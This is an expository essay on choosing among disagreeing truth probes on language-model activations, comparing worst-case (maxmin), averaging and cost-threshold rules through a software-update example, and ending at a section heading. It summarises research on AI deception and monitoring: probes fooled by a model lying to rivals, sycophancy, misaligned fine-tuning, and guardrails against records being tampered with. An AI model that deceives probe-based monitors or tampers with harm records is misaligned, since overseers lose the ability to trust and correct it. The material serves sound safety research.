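# Choosing which truth probe to act on when probes disagree: worst-case and precautionary rules under unequal costs of error

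## Why truth probes disagree, and the decision this forces

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to score a statement as true or false. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. A typical probe takes one such list, usually the one at the last word of the statement, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This kind of probe is linear, and its weights define a single direction in the space of activations.

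Researchers build truth probes because a model's written answers do not reliably show what it has learned. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. If the model's activations carry a usable sign of truth, people could read it directly, even on questions no human can answer.

Several probes can fit the same evidence. Two of them may agree on every statement that people can check, yet give opposite scores to the statement the decision depends on. The person relying on them still has to act, and decision theory and the literature on precaution offer conflicting rules for what to do.

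### How contrast-consistent search finds a probe

The simplest way to make a truth probe is to collect statements that people have labelled true or false and fit the probe's weights to those labels. This works only where people can supply correct labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels.

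CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher writes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in this contrast pair is true, but CCS uses no labels showing which. The researcher runs the model on both statements and records the activations, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". Without this subtraction, the easiest difference to find between the two groups would be whether the statement ends in "Yes" or "No".

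What remains is to search for weights. Write p(yes) for the score that the probe gives to the "Yes" statement and p(no) for its score on the "No" statement. The search minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

- consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term is based on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for such a pair incur a consistency penalty of 0.49, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 incur none. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also incur no consistency penalty, so the confidence term penalizes uncertain scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 incur a confidence penalty of 0.25, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 incur only 0.01. To answer a new question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and a result above 0.5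 counts as "Yes".

Even a successful search does not show which of a probe's two answers means "true", because a probe that calls every true statement false and every false one true can have exactly the same total penalty as the correct probe. Burns and colleagues sidestepped this in their tests by using whichever reading was more accurate. They also sketched a way to choose the reading without labels, using statements joined by "and".

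The results attracted a lot of follow-up work. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 percent. In one test, Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS did not fall. The activations seemed to track the truth more closely than the model's output did.

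Later work changed the explanation of why CCS succeeds when it does. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each penalty in turn. On a set of statements about cities, the full method scored 99 percent, the confidence term alone 98 percent and the consistency term alone 70 percent. They showed that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary most. The logical property that motivated the method therefore contributes less to its success than its designers supposed, and the method depends heavily on truth being a prominent feature of the data. Where truth is less prominent, the result depends partly on the random starting weights. On one dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy averaged 71 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points over 30 runs that differed only in those weights.

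### The conjecture that only a few candidates exist

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, did not expect the method to single out one answer in a much more capable model. Such a model might represent several features that behave like truth: what the model believes, what a human would say (which helps predict human text), and perhaps what a misaligned AI system would say. Each gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so CCS could find any of them.

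Burns conjectured in 2022 that the list would nonetheless be short. Representing whether an answer is true and whether people would think so may help a model answer a random question, but a standing record of what Bill Gates in particular would think would be of little use. If so, a researcher could modify CCS to list all the truth-like features and would then need only a little more information to choose among them, usually one to three bits in Burns's imagining. One bit is enough to choose between two options, and three bits are enough for eight. Burns didn't think that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 options, would be very different.

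Burns also suggested ways to supply the missing bits without human labels. On a question too hard for any person, the feature for "what a human would say" should be near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should be near 0 or 1, which would tell the two apart. The proposal concerns future models that know things people do not, and he doubted that the models of 2022 had beliefs in any deep sense.

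Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) rejected the conjecture in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They argued that language models can represent a great many features, and that features for other people's beliefs are useful for predicting text from the internet. Examples include what different political groups hold, what various superstitions imply, and what a famous person thinks. The list of such features could therefore be very long.

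No experiment has yet counted the candidate probes, and the count depends on when two probes are considered different. In a 2023 experiment cited by Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger constructed multiple probes with low CCS penalties and high accuracy. But two probes with different weights may classify every statement the same way. Someone who has to act can count such probes as one candidate, because the choice between probes matters only when their answers differ.

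### Evidence that candidates come apart

Farquhar and colleagues first proved that the CCS penalties cannot, by themselves, favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can give the "Yes" statement a score of 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not, and give the "No" statement the opposite score. The two scores always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both penalties are zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that the search would find it.

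In one of their experiments, they took film reviews and randomly inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. CCS and two other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers noted that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, in which case it still wasn't tracking the review.

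A subtler version is closer to what an operator would face. The task was to name the topic of a text. Alice answered the sample questions correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt gave her dislike of capitalism as the reason. The researchers trained CCS probes on the model Chinchilla from 50 random starting points. The probes did well on all other topics, but on texts about companies almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer, while the rest mostly gave the right one. An operator who could check only the other topics would have had no reason to prefer either group. The two simpler label-free methods stayed highly accurate on the company texts, so the split is specific to CCS in this setting and does not extend to every method. But the wider tendency persists in newer work. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports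 that, on a set of political statements, most of the methods it tested tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for correctness.

Labels do not remove the problem. Studies of labelled probes usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

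An AUROC near 0 does occur in practice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from the fourth layer onwards of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked new statements of this type almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They had apparently learned something closer to whether the place names belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well, so in this case choosing a better layer fixes the problem, provided someone thinks to test for it.

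The failures also occur across different kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two types of lying. In the sycophantic type, a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the type they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

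Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the type it was fitted to. Probes fitted to one of the five ordinary truth types also worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance on the two types of lying, at about 0.55. The probe fitted to expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, well below chance, partly because true statements count as lies in its training data. The sycophancy result is the more worrying of the two for a practical monitor, because deployed models do agree with confident users.

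*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions of probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. The probes were fitted on seven sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Probes transferred well only between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions. Ying and colleagues object to this measure because activations vary along relatively few directions, while ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to thousands of others that hardly affect a probe's score. When they corrected for this, similarity between probes predicted transfer almost perfectly.

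The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their types of truth and lying, and it worked on every type, so a shared direction exists. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on many tasks still did poorly on a task left out of the training data. A model can therefore have a general truth direction that probes trained on the available examples may not find.

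A game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows clearly why truth probes disagree. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so the data cannot determine which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Collecting more conversations with allies would not help.

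With rivals the two quantities are opposites, so the ambiguity matters there. Jayabahu fitted two probes to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under instructions to deceive rivals, one on the wording of the prompt actually in use and the other on a reference wording. Both were right on every held-out ally conversation, but on the same set of rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. In a separate test on a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe fitted on allies alone had an AUROC of 0.006, and a probe fitted on both groups had an AUROC of 1.000. Fitting on both groups requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have. The game is also artificial. In the main experiments the prompt states the bit outright, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it.

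Even a probe that tracks the model's beliefs perfectly would not always track the truth, because the model can be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, constructed cases in which a model endorses an incorrect answer or rejects a correct one. Conventional probes for correctness often ranked the endorsed errors above the rejected correct answers. Burns was looking for what the model believes, which can mislead a person who wants to know what is true before deciding whether to act.

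Some evidence suggests, however, that models don't readily replace their own view with a character's. If they did, truth probe scores should shift whenever a model plays a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures and tested it on falsehoods that those figures would have accepted. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones, the training raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, so at least one truth-like direction stays fairly steady while the model's words change. The same study found a larger shift, of 0.28, for false claims about historical atrocities in a model that harmful fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Neither figure shows how many other truth-like directions the model contains, or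 whether a search without labels would find the steady one.

### The software update

A candidate is a truth-like probe that is still consistent with the available evidence, and the candidate set contains all the candidates. The claim is the statement whose truth is in question. A miss is acting on a false claim, for instance by installing a harmful update. A false alarm is not acting on a true claim. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

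Suppose a company uses a language model to review changes to its servers, and the claim is "this software update is safe". Two candidate probes remain, and they have agreed on every earlier update that the company's engineers could check. On this one, to use invented numbers, probe A gives the claim 0.95 and probe B gives it 0.30.

The example also treats the outputs as calibrated probabilities. If probe A tracks the truth, 95 in 100 claims with its score are true, and if probe B does, 30 in 100 claims with its score are true. Real probes aren't guaranteed to be calibrated, even with a perfect AUROC, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks statements and not whether its scores match how often those statements are true. The example assumes calibration so that the disagreement can be studied separately from this problem.

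Installing the update gains 1 if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. Holding is worth 0 for now.

| Action | The update is safe | The update is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Install | +1 | −L |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

A miss loses L compared with holding, and a false alarm forfeits a gain of 1, so the cost ratio in this example is L.

If the claim is true with probability p, the expected value of installing is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when L is less than p/(1 − p). Installing is therefore worthwhile if L is below 19 using probe A's probability, or below about 0.43 using probe B's. The company can install when L is below 0.43 and hold when L is above 19 without settling which probe to believe. Between those values, the decision depends on which probe it believes. At L = 10, for example, the expected value of installing is 0.45 using probe A's probability and −6.7 using probe B's.

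Holding the update is also a choice, and it leaves the old software running with any security flaw the update would have fixed. Setting the value of holding to 0 is a simplification, and a different value can change which probe is the cautious one to follow.

People have proposed three ways for the company to decide what to do. Maxmin expected utility scores each action by its lowest expected value over the candidate set and picks the action with the highest score. Averaging gives each candidate a weight, combines their probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected value. The third approach favours caution only under stated conditions, such as when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

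## Judging each action by its worst candidate

Maxmin expected utility scores each action by its lowest expected value over the candidate set, so the company can decide about the update without settling which probe to believe or how far to trust each one. The rule comes from economics, where it helped to explain how people bet when they do not know the odds. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins the prize. A range of estimates of the unknown mix can explain this preference, but a single estimate cannot, because it would have to put the chances of red and black both below one half. Someone who thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, and who judges a bet by its lowest chance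 of winning, scores a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for the known urn.

### The rule applied to the update

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Let C be a set of probability distributions and u a person's utility. Then:

- value of an action f = the minimum, over every p in C, of the expected utility of f under p

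The person prefers the action with the higher value. For the update, p is simply the probability that the claim is true, so the two values are:

- value of installing = the minimum, over every p in C, of p − (1 − p)L
- value of holding = 0

Suppose the loss from a harmful update equals the gain from a safe one, so that L = 1. Installing is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 using probe A's probability and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 using probe B's. Its maxmin value is the lower of these, −0.40, which is less than 0, so the company holds.

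In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, C is convex, so it also contains every weighted average of its members. With probes A and B, it contains every probability from 0.30 to 0.95. The added probabilities don't lower the minimum expected value, because expected value is linear in p and is therefore lowest at one end of the range, where one of the two probes lies. At L = 1, the value of installing is 2p − 1, which rises from −0.40 to 0.90 over this range. An equal mixture of the probes gives p = 0.625 and a value of 0.25, halfway between. The same result holds for any action and any number of probes, since a mixture's expected value is an average of the values under each probe, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

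With these payoffs, the probe with the lower probability always gives the lower value for installing. The company therefore installs only when L is below about 0.43, the limit for probe B, and holds throughout the range where the probes disagree. Because holding has the same payoff whether or not the claim is true, maxmin is equivalent here to an any-objection rule, under which the company holds whenever holding has the higher value under at least one candidate.

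### What the rule assumes about preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule, for some set C and some utility function, exactly when their preferences meet a short list of conditions. Most of them also belong to expected utility theory. The person can rank any two actions, the ranking is transitive, and an action that does at least as well in every circumstance ranks at least as high. Expected utility theory also has an independence condition, which says that mixing two actions with the same third action never changes how they rank. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced it with two weaker conditions, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence.

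Uncertainty aversion means that a person who finds two actions equally good also finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the update is safe, and another pays 6 if it is not. The lowest expected payoff is 0.30 for both bets, under probe B for the first and probe A for the second. A person who uses maxmin therefore finds them equally good.

Taking half of each bet pays 0.5 if the update is safe and 3 if it is not. The expected payoff is 0.625 under probe A and 2.25 under probe B, so the lowest expected payoff is more than twice that of either bet alone. The bets do badly under different probes, so each partly makes up for the other's low expected payoff. Someone who relies on a single probability sees no such advantage, because if they value the two bets equally, they value the mixture the same.

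Certainty independence requires that mixing two actions with a third leave their ranking unchanged only when the third has a sure payoff. A sure payoff is the same whichever probe is right, so mixing it in provides no insurance and should not change the ranking. Fixed costs therefore do not affect the decision. If reviewing the update costs 0.1 whatever the company then does, the value of installing falls from −0.40 to −0.50 and that of holding from 0 to −0.10, so the company still holds. Doubling every gain and loss would not change its choice either.

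Giving up full independence has a price. Among other things, a person who follows maxmin may sometimes refuse free information.

### How unanimity leads to maxmin

The 1989 theorem derives the set C from a person's given preferences. It does not show that a company should put the outputs of its truth probes into C. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives maxmin from a starting point closer to the evidence.

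"Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model" distinguishes two kinds of rational preference. A preference is objectively rational if the person who holds it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. The paper models objectively rational preferences with a unanimity rule, under which one action is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every candidate.

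Unanimity settles some decisions about the update. At L = 0.2, installing is worth 0.94 using probe A's probability and 0.16 using probe B's, so installing is better under both. At L = 20, the values are −0.05 and −13.7, so holding is better under both. At L = 1, the probes disagree and unanimity gives no answer, but the company still has to choose whether to install.

Two further conditions fill the gap. Consistency requires the final decision to respect every preference established by unanimity. Caution requires the person to regard a sure payoff as at least as good as an uncertain action, unless every candidate makes the uncertain action at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues proved that these conditions, together with certainty independence and some basic requirements, lead to maxmin over the same set of candidates that the unanimity rule uses. Uncertainty aversion follows from Caution,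 so it no longer has to be assumed.

In the update example, suppose that L = 1 and the company can take a sure payoff instead of installing. If the sure payoff is −0.50, installing is better under both probes, so by Consistency the company installs. If it is −0.30, installing is worse under probe B, so by Caution the company takes the sure payoff. The company switches at −0.40, the lowest expected value of installing over the candidate set. It can find a sure equivalent for every action in this way and compare them. This also works when no action has a certain payoff, for example because holding would leave a security flaw in place.

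The result clarifies what supporters and critics of maxmin disagree about. Consistency is hard to reject, since it only requires people to act on preferences they can justify to everyone. Caution is a much stronger requirement, as Gilboa and colleagues say. They link it to the extreme character of maxmin and acknowledge that critics have often called worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

If the person drops Caution but keeps Consistency, the final decision can rest on a smaller set of probabilities within C. If the final ranking also satisfies full independence, that set shrinks to a single probability, and the person maximizes ordinary expected utility. So a company can follow the probes wherever they agree and still reject maxmin where they disagree.

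### Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance

A defence of Caution has to explain why the worst candidate deserves so much attention. Lara Buchak distinguishes two possible reasons in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when people know the precise probabilities.

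*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) gives the example of a trip to the beach that has a utility of 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the trip's expected utility is 4. A risk-avoidant person accepts these probabilities but gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the 0.8 chance of at least warm weather counts for only 0.64, and the 0.4 chance of hot weather for only 0.16, the value of the trip falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

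Ambiguity aversion applies when the probabilities themselves are in doubt. Suppose one set of probabilities for cold, warm and hot weather is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and another is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected utility of the trip is 4.7 on the first set and 3.3 on the second. A maximally ambiguity-averse person values the trip at 3.3, as maxmin requires. A more moderate person might give the higher figure a quarter of the weight and value the trip at 3.65.

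The dispute between probes A and B is of this kind, since nobody knows which probability to use. Buchak mentions a close parallel from climate science. When three plausible models give different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists generally report the range or all three figures instead of an average. The company could also adopt a moderate version of ambiguity aversion. At L = 1, the company would still hold unless it gave more than about 31 percent of the weight to the more favourable value.

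However, the company may be cautious for reasons other than ambiguity aversion. Suppose both probes had given the claim a probability of 0.625. Installing would then have a maxmin value of 0.25, so the company would install the update. A risk-avoidant company might still refuse. If it squared probabilities, as in the beach example, the 0.625 chance of a good result would count for about 0.39, and installing would be worth about −0.22. A company that worries mainly about the damage from a harmful update has reason to be careful even when its probes agree, and maxmin gives it no extra protection in that case.

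Buchak concludes that risk avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for guarding against serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. She thinks risk avoidance correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. Because her argument is about that principle, it does not show that ambiguity aversion is the wrong response to conflicting probes, but it does suggest that a company should ask whether the disagreement or the possible harm troubles it more.

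Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that avoiding ambiguity is a rational aim. He proposes robustness as the aim instead, and argues that robust choices depend on context and may legitimately break standard rules of consistency. Robustness is probably closer to what an engineer wants from a worst-case rule, because an engineer who doesn't mind unknown probabilities may still want to know that an action is acceptable whichever candidate is right.

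### The committee argument and the harm bound

The strongest argument for a guarantee of this kind comes from AI safety research. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories about the world all fit the available data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

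Averaging the estimates gives each member an equal vote, which works well when the majority agrees with the correct member but can fail when the correct member is in the minority. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 90 percent. The average is 9.9 percent, so a committee that allows anything below 10 percent would approve the action, even though the tenth member may be right. If the committee uses the highest estimate instead, the correct member's estimate cannot be higher than the one it uses.

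Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by posterior probability. This is proportional to a theory's prior probability, meaning its credibility before the data, multiplied by the probability that the theory gives to the data. They then exclude theories whose posterior is too low, using a parameter α between 0 and 1:

- rank the theories from most to least probable
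- keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it

For example, suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. With α = 0.1, the second theory stays because its posterior is above the threshold of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The third drops out because its posterior is below 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.1. With α = 0.04, all three stay. A smaller α means a larger set and a more cautious decision.

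The harm bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- probability of harm under the true theory ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

Here δ is the chance of failure the user will accept. The bound holds for every action at every time, provided α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof bounds how far the true theory's posterior is likely to fall. Data generated by the true theory may lower its posterior for a while, but 1 divided by that posterior does not increase on average, so the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This level is above α, and no combined posterior can exceed 1, so the true theory stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true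 theory's own.

An operator could use the bound as a guardrail, a check that blocks any action whose highest estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. For the update, probe A estimates the probability of harm at 0.05 and probe B at 0.70, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 blocks the installation. Maxmin gives the same decision at L = 1, where installing is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 0.5.

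The proof does not require independent observations, which suits an AI system whose actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source, where the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The user can then look for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. After enough data, that theory's estimate of the probability of harm will be at least as high as the true theory's. The result does not establish how much data is enough.

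The condition on α is demanding. If probes A and B are the only candidates, each with a prior of 0.5, and the company accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, α must be below 0.025. Either probe can then block an update until its posterior falls to about 2.5 percent. With 1,024 equally credible candidates, the number that Collin Burns thought would still be manageable, α must be below about 0.00005. So the guarantee requires much more caution when the list of truth-like features is long. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no value of α satisfies the condition. In practice, nobody can check the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true.

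The bound is most useful when more data cannot settle which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. A truth probe and a probe for what a human would say may likewise agree on every question that people can check. Averaging would leave the decision dependent on the prior weights indefinitely. With a small enough α, the set is very likely to contain both theories while the recording works. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

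Judging each action by its worst candidate can be too cautious. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. In their simulated gambling game, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action.

A more basic difficulty is that truth probes are not theories in this sense. A theory here assigns probabilities to everything the system observes, which is how the data raise or lower its posterior, whereas a truth probe only scores statements. The company would need some other way to calculate how credible each probe is. The forum post that introduced the work, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, addresses a similar concern. Its author agrees that obtaining the Bayesian posterior and the estimates of harm is the hard part, and that it may require a way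 to elicit latent knowledge, meaning to get a model to report what it knows. Truth probes are meant to do something close to this.

### Later designs from the same researchers

Later work from this group still emphasizes caution but relies less on the single worst theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", which estimates probabilities and does not pursue goals of its own, acting as a guardrail for another AI system. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy, so it could reject an action that is harmless on the most natural reading but harmful on another. This approach resembles the committee argument, but it considers different readings of a rule instead of different theories about the world.

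The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a fixed threshold compared with withholding it. For instance, raising the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent increases the natural log of the odds by about 0.70.

Both estimates come from one posterior that averages over the theories. A theory that predicts disaster makes the estimate worse in proportion to its weight, but it cannot block an answer by itself, as it could under the 2024 bound. The threshold can be set low to compensate, but a correct theory with little weight might still be outweighed, which was also the original committee's problem. The 2026 guarantee is also relative to the posterior, and the paper treats whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers as a separate question.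 The paper also states that it only partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies another alternative, co-developed by Michael Cohen, who also worked on the 2024 bound. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and believes it could lose a great deal. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

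This agent maximizes ordinary expected value using one weighted mixture of world models. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast it with maxmin over several priors and with an earlier agent by Cohen and Marcus Hutter that was pessimistic across world models. They describe the new agent as simpler and prove a tighter safety bound for it. The proofs still assume that the true environment is among the models in the mixture.

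These designs weaken the case for maxmin as the only route to caution, because a large enough possible loss can make an averaging agent careful too. But they lack the protection that the committee argument offers the operator when most of the weight opposes the correct theory. The 2024 paper also gives a practical reason to look for alternatives, which is that approximating the set of credible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

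### Requiring every correlated variable to hold

A similar idea has come up in online discussions of eliciting latent knowledge. In the usual example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. Researchers want to train a reporter, which is in effect a truth probe for the question "is the diamond safe?"

Perfect aliasing is again the problem, because many variables match each other in every training example. When the diamond is safe, light bounces off it and reaches the camera, the camera's electronics respond, and the person watching believes that the diamond is safe. Outside training, these variables can differ. A thief might replace the diamond and feed a false image to the camera, so that the electronics respond as usual and the person still believes the diamond is safe, even though it is gone and no light from it reaches the camera.

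One contributor to the discussion proposed training a reporter that answers "true" only when all the relevant variables hold. Each variable is in effect a candidate, and any one of them can prevent a "true" answer. If the diamond's actual safety is among them, the reporter cannot answer "true" when the diamond is gone, even if nobody knows which variable is the right one. The harm bound relies on the same reasoning, since a worst-case check over a set is safe if the set includes the truth.

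The same contributor worried that such a reporter would be too conservative. Moving the diamond to another part of the room would make one variable false if it describes where the diamond was a moment earlier. Turning off the lights would make several others false, including the human's belief that the diamond is safe. The diamond would be fine in both cases, but the reporter's output would not reflect that. The contributor also noted that the proposal was probably not quite right in general.

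The company could have the same problem. Its probes might track whether the update is safe, whether it passes the automated tests, and whether an experienced engineer would expect it to be safe. A safe update with an unusual design might fail the last of these and be rejected. Only the variable for actual safety is needed to prevent misses, so each extra variable can only add to the good updates that the company rejects.

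### Whether maxmin ignores credibility

A common objection to maxmin is that it ignores how credible each candidate is. At L = 0.4, installing is worth 0.93 using probe A's probability and 0.02 using probe B's, so the company installs. If someone then finds a third probe that gives the claim a probability of only 0.10, installing is worth −0.26 using that probability. The company then has to hold, whether the new probe has an excellent record or is only just consistent with the evidence.

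Defenders of maxmin can reply that credibility matters earlier, when the company decides which probes belong in the candidate set. Gilboa and colleagues allow for this, noting that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and they compare it to choosing a significance level in a statistical test. The parameter α in the 2024 harm bound makes the choice of candidates explicit.

Suppose the three probes began with equal priors and now have posteriors of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, with the new probe last. If α is 0.02, the new probe stays in the set and the company holds. If α is 0.05, the probe drops out and the company installs. With a prior of one third for the true candidate, the guaranteed probability that it stays in the set is about 94 percent at the lower α and about 85 percent at the higher one. Raising α therefore lets the company exclude the doubtful probe, but it also increases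 the chance of excluding the true candidate.

The cut-off α only partly answers the objection that maxmin must treat every conceivable candidate alike, because a probe's credibility has no further effect once it is in the set. With α at 0.02, a probe with a posterior of 0.021 can block the update as easily as one with 0.60, while a probe with 0.019 has no influence. To apply the cut-off, the company also needs a posterior for each probe, and it could use those same posteriors to weight the probes' answers.

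## Weighing the candidates against each other

If w is the weight that averaging gives to probe A, and probe B gets the rest, the calculation for the update is:

- pooled probability = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.30

Equal weights give a pooled probability of 0.625. Whether this justifies installing depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes.

### The threshold for acting

Let G be the gain the company forgoes when it holds back a safe update, which the example has so far set at 1. Holding is still worth 0, so installing is worthwhile when its expected value is at least 0:

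- pG − (1 − p)L ≥ 0
- p(L + G) ≥ L
- p ≥ L / (L + G)

The company should therefore act only if the probability of the claim is at least L / (L + G). If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.9. Doubling both L and G leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold for binary classifiers, allowing a different cost for each combination of decision and truth. The threshold is the extra cost of one mistake divided by the sum of the extra costs of both mistakes.

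Following Elkan's formula can mean acting against the more probable answer. In one of his examples, a bank must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. For a payment of $1,000, the threshold for approval is therefore a probability of about 0.96 that the payment is legitimate, so the bank should refuse one that is 95 percent likely to be legitimate.

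Elkan also warns against measuring missed gains and actual losses from different starting points. The company could make this mistake by entering both a gain of 1 for installing a safe update and a loss of 1 for holding it back. That would count G twice and lower the threshold at L = 1 from 0.5 to 0.33.

The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, which real probes may not provide. Elkan discusses a common type of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he advises finding the best cut-off by experiment. An operator could do the same with a truth probe if they had labelled cases similar to the one in question.

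### Whether a penalty for disagreement counts the danger twice

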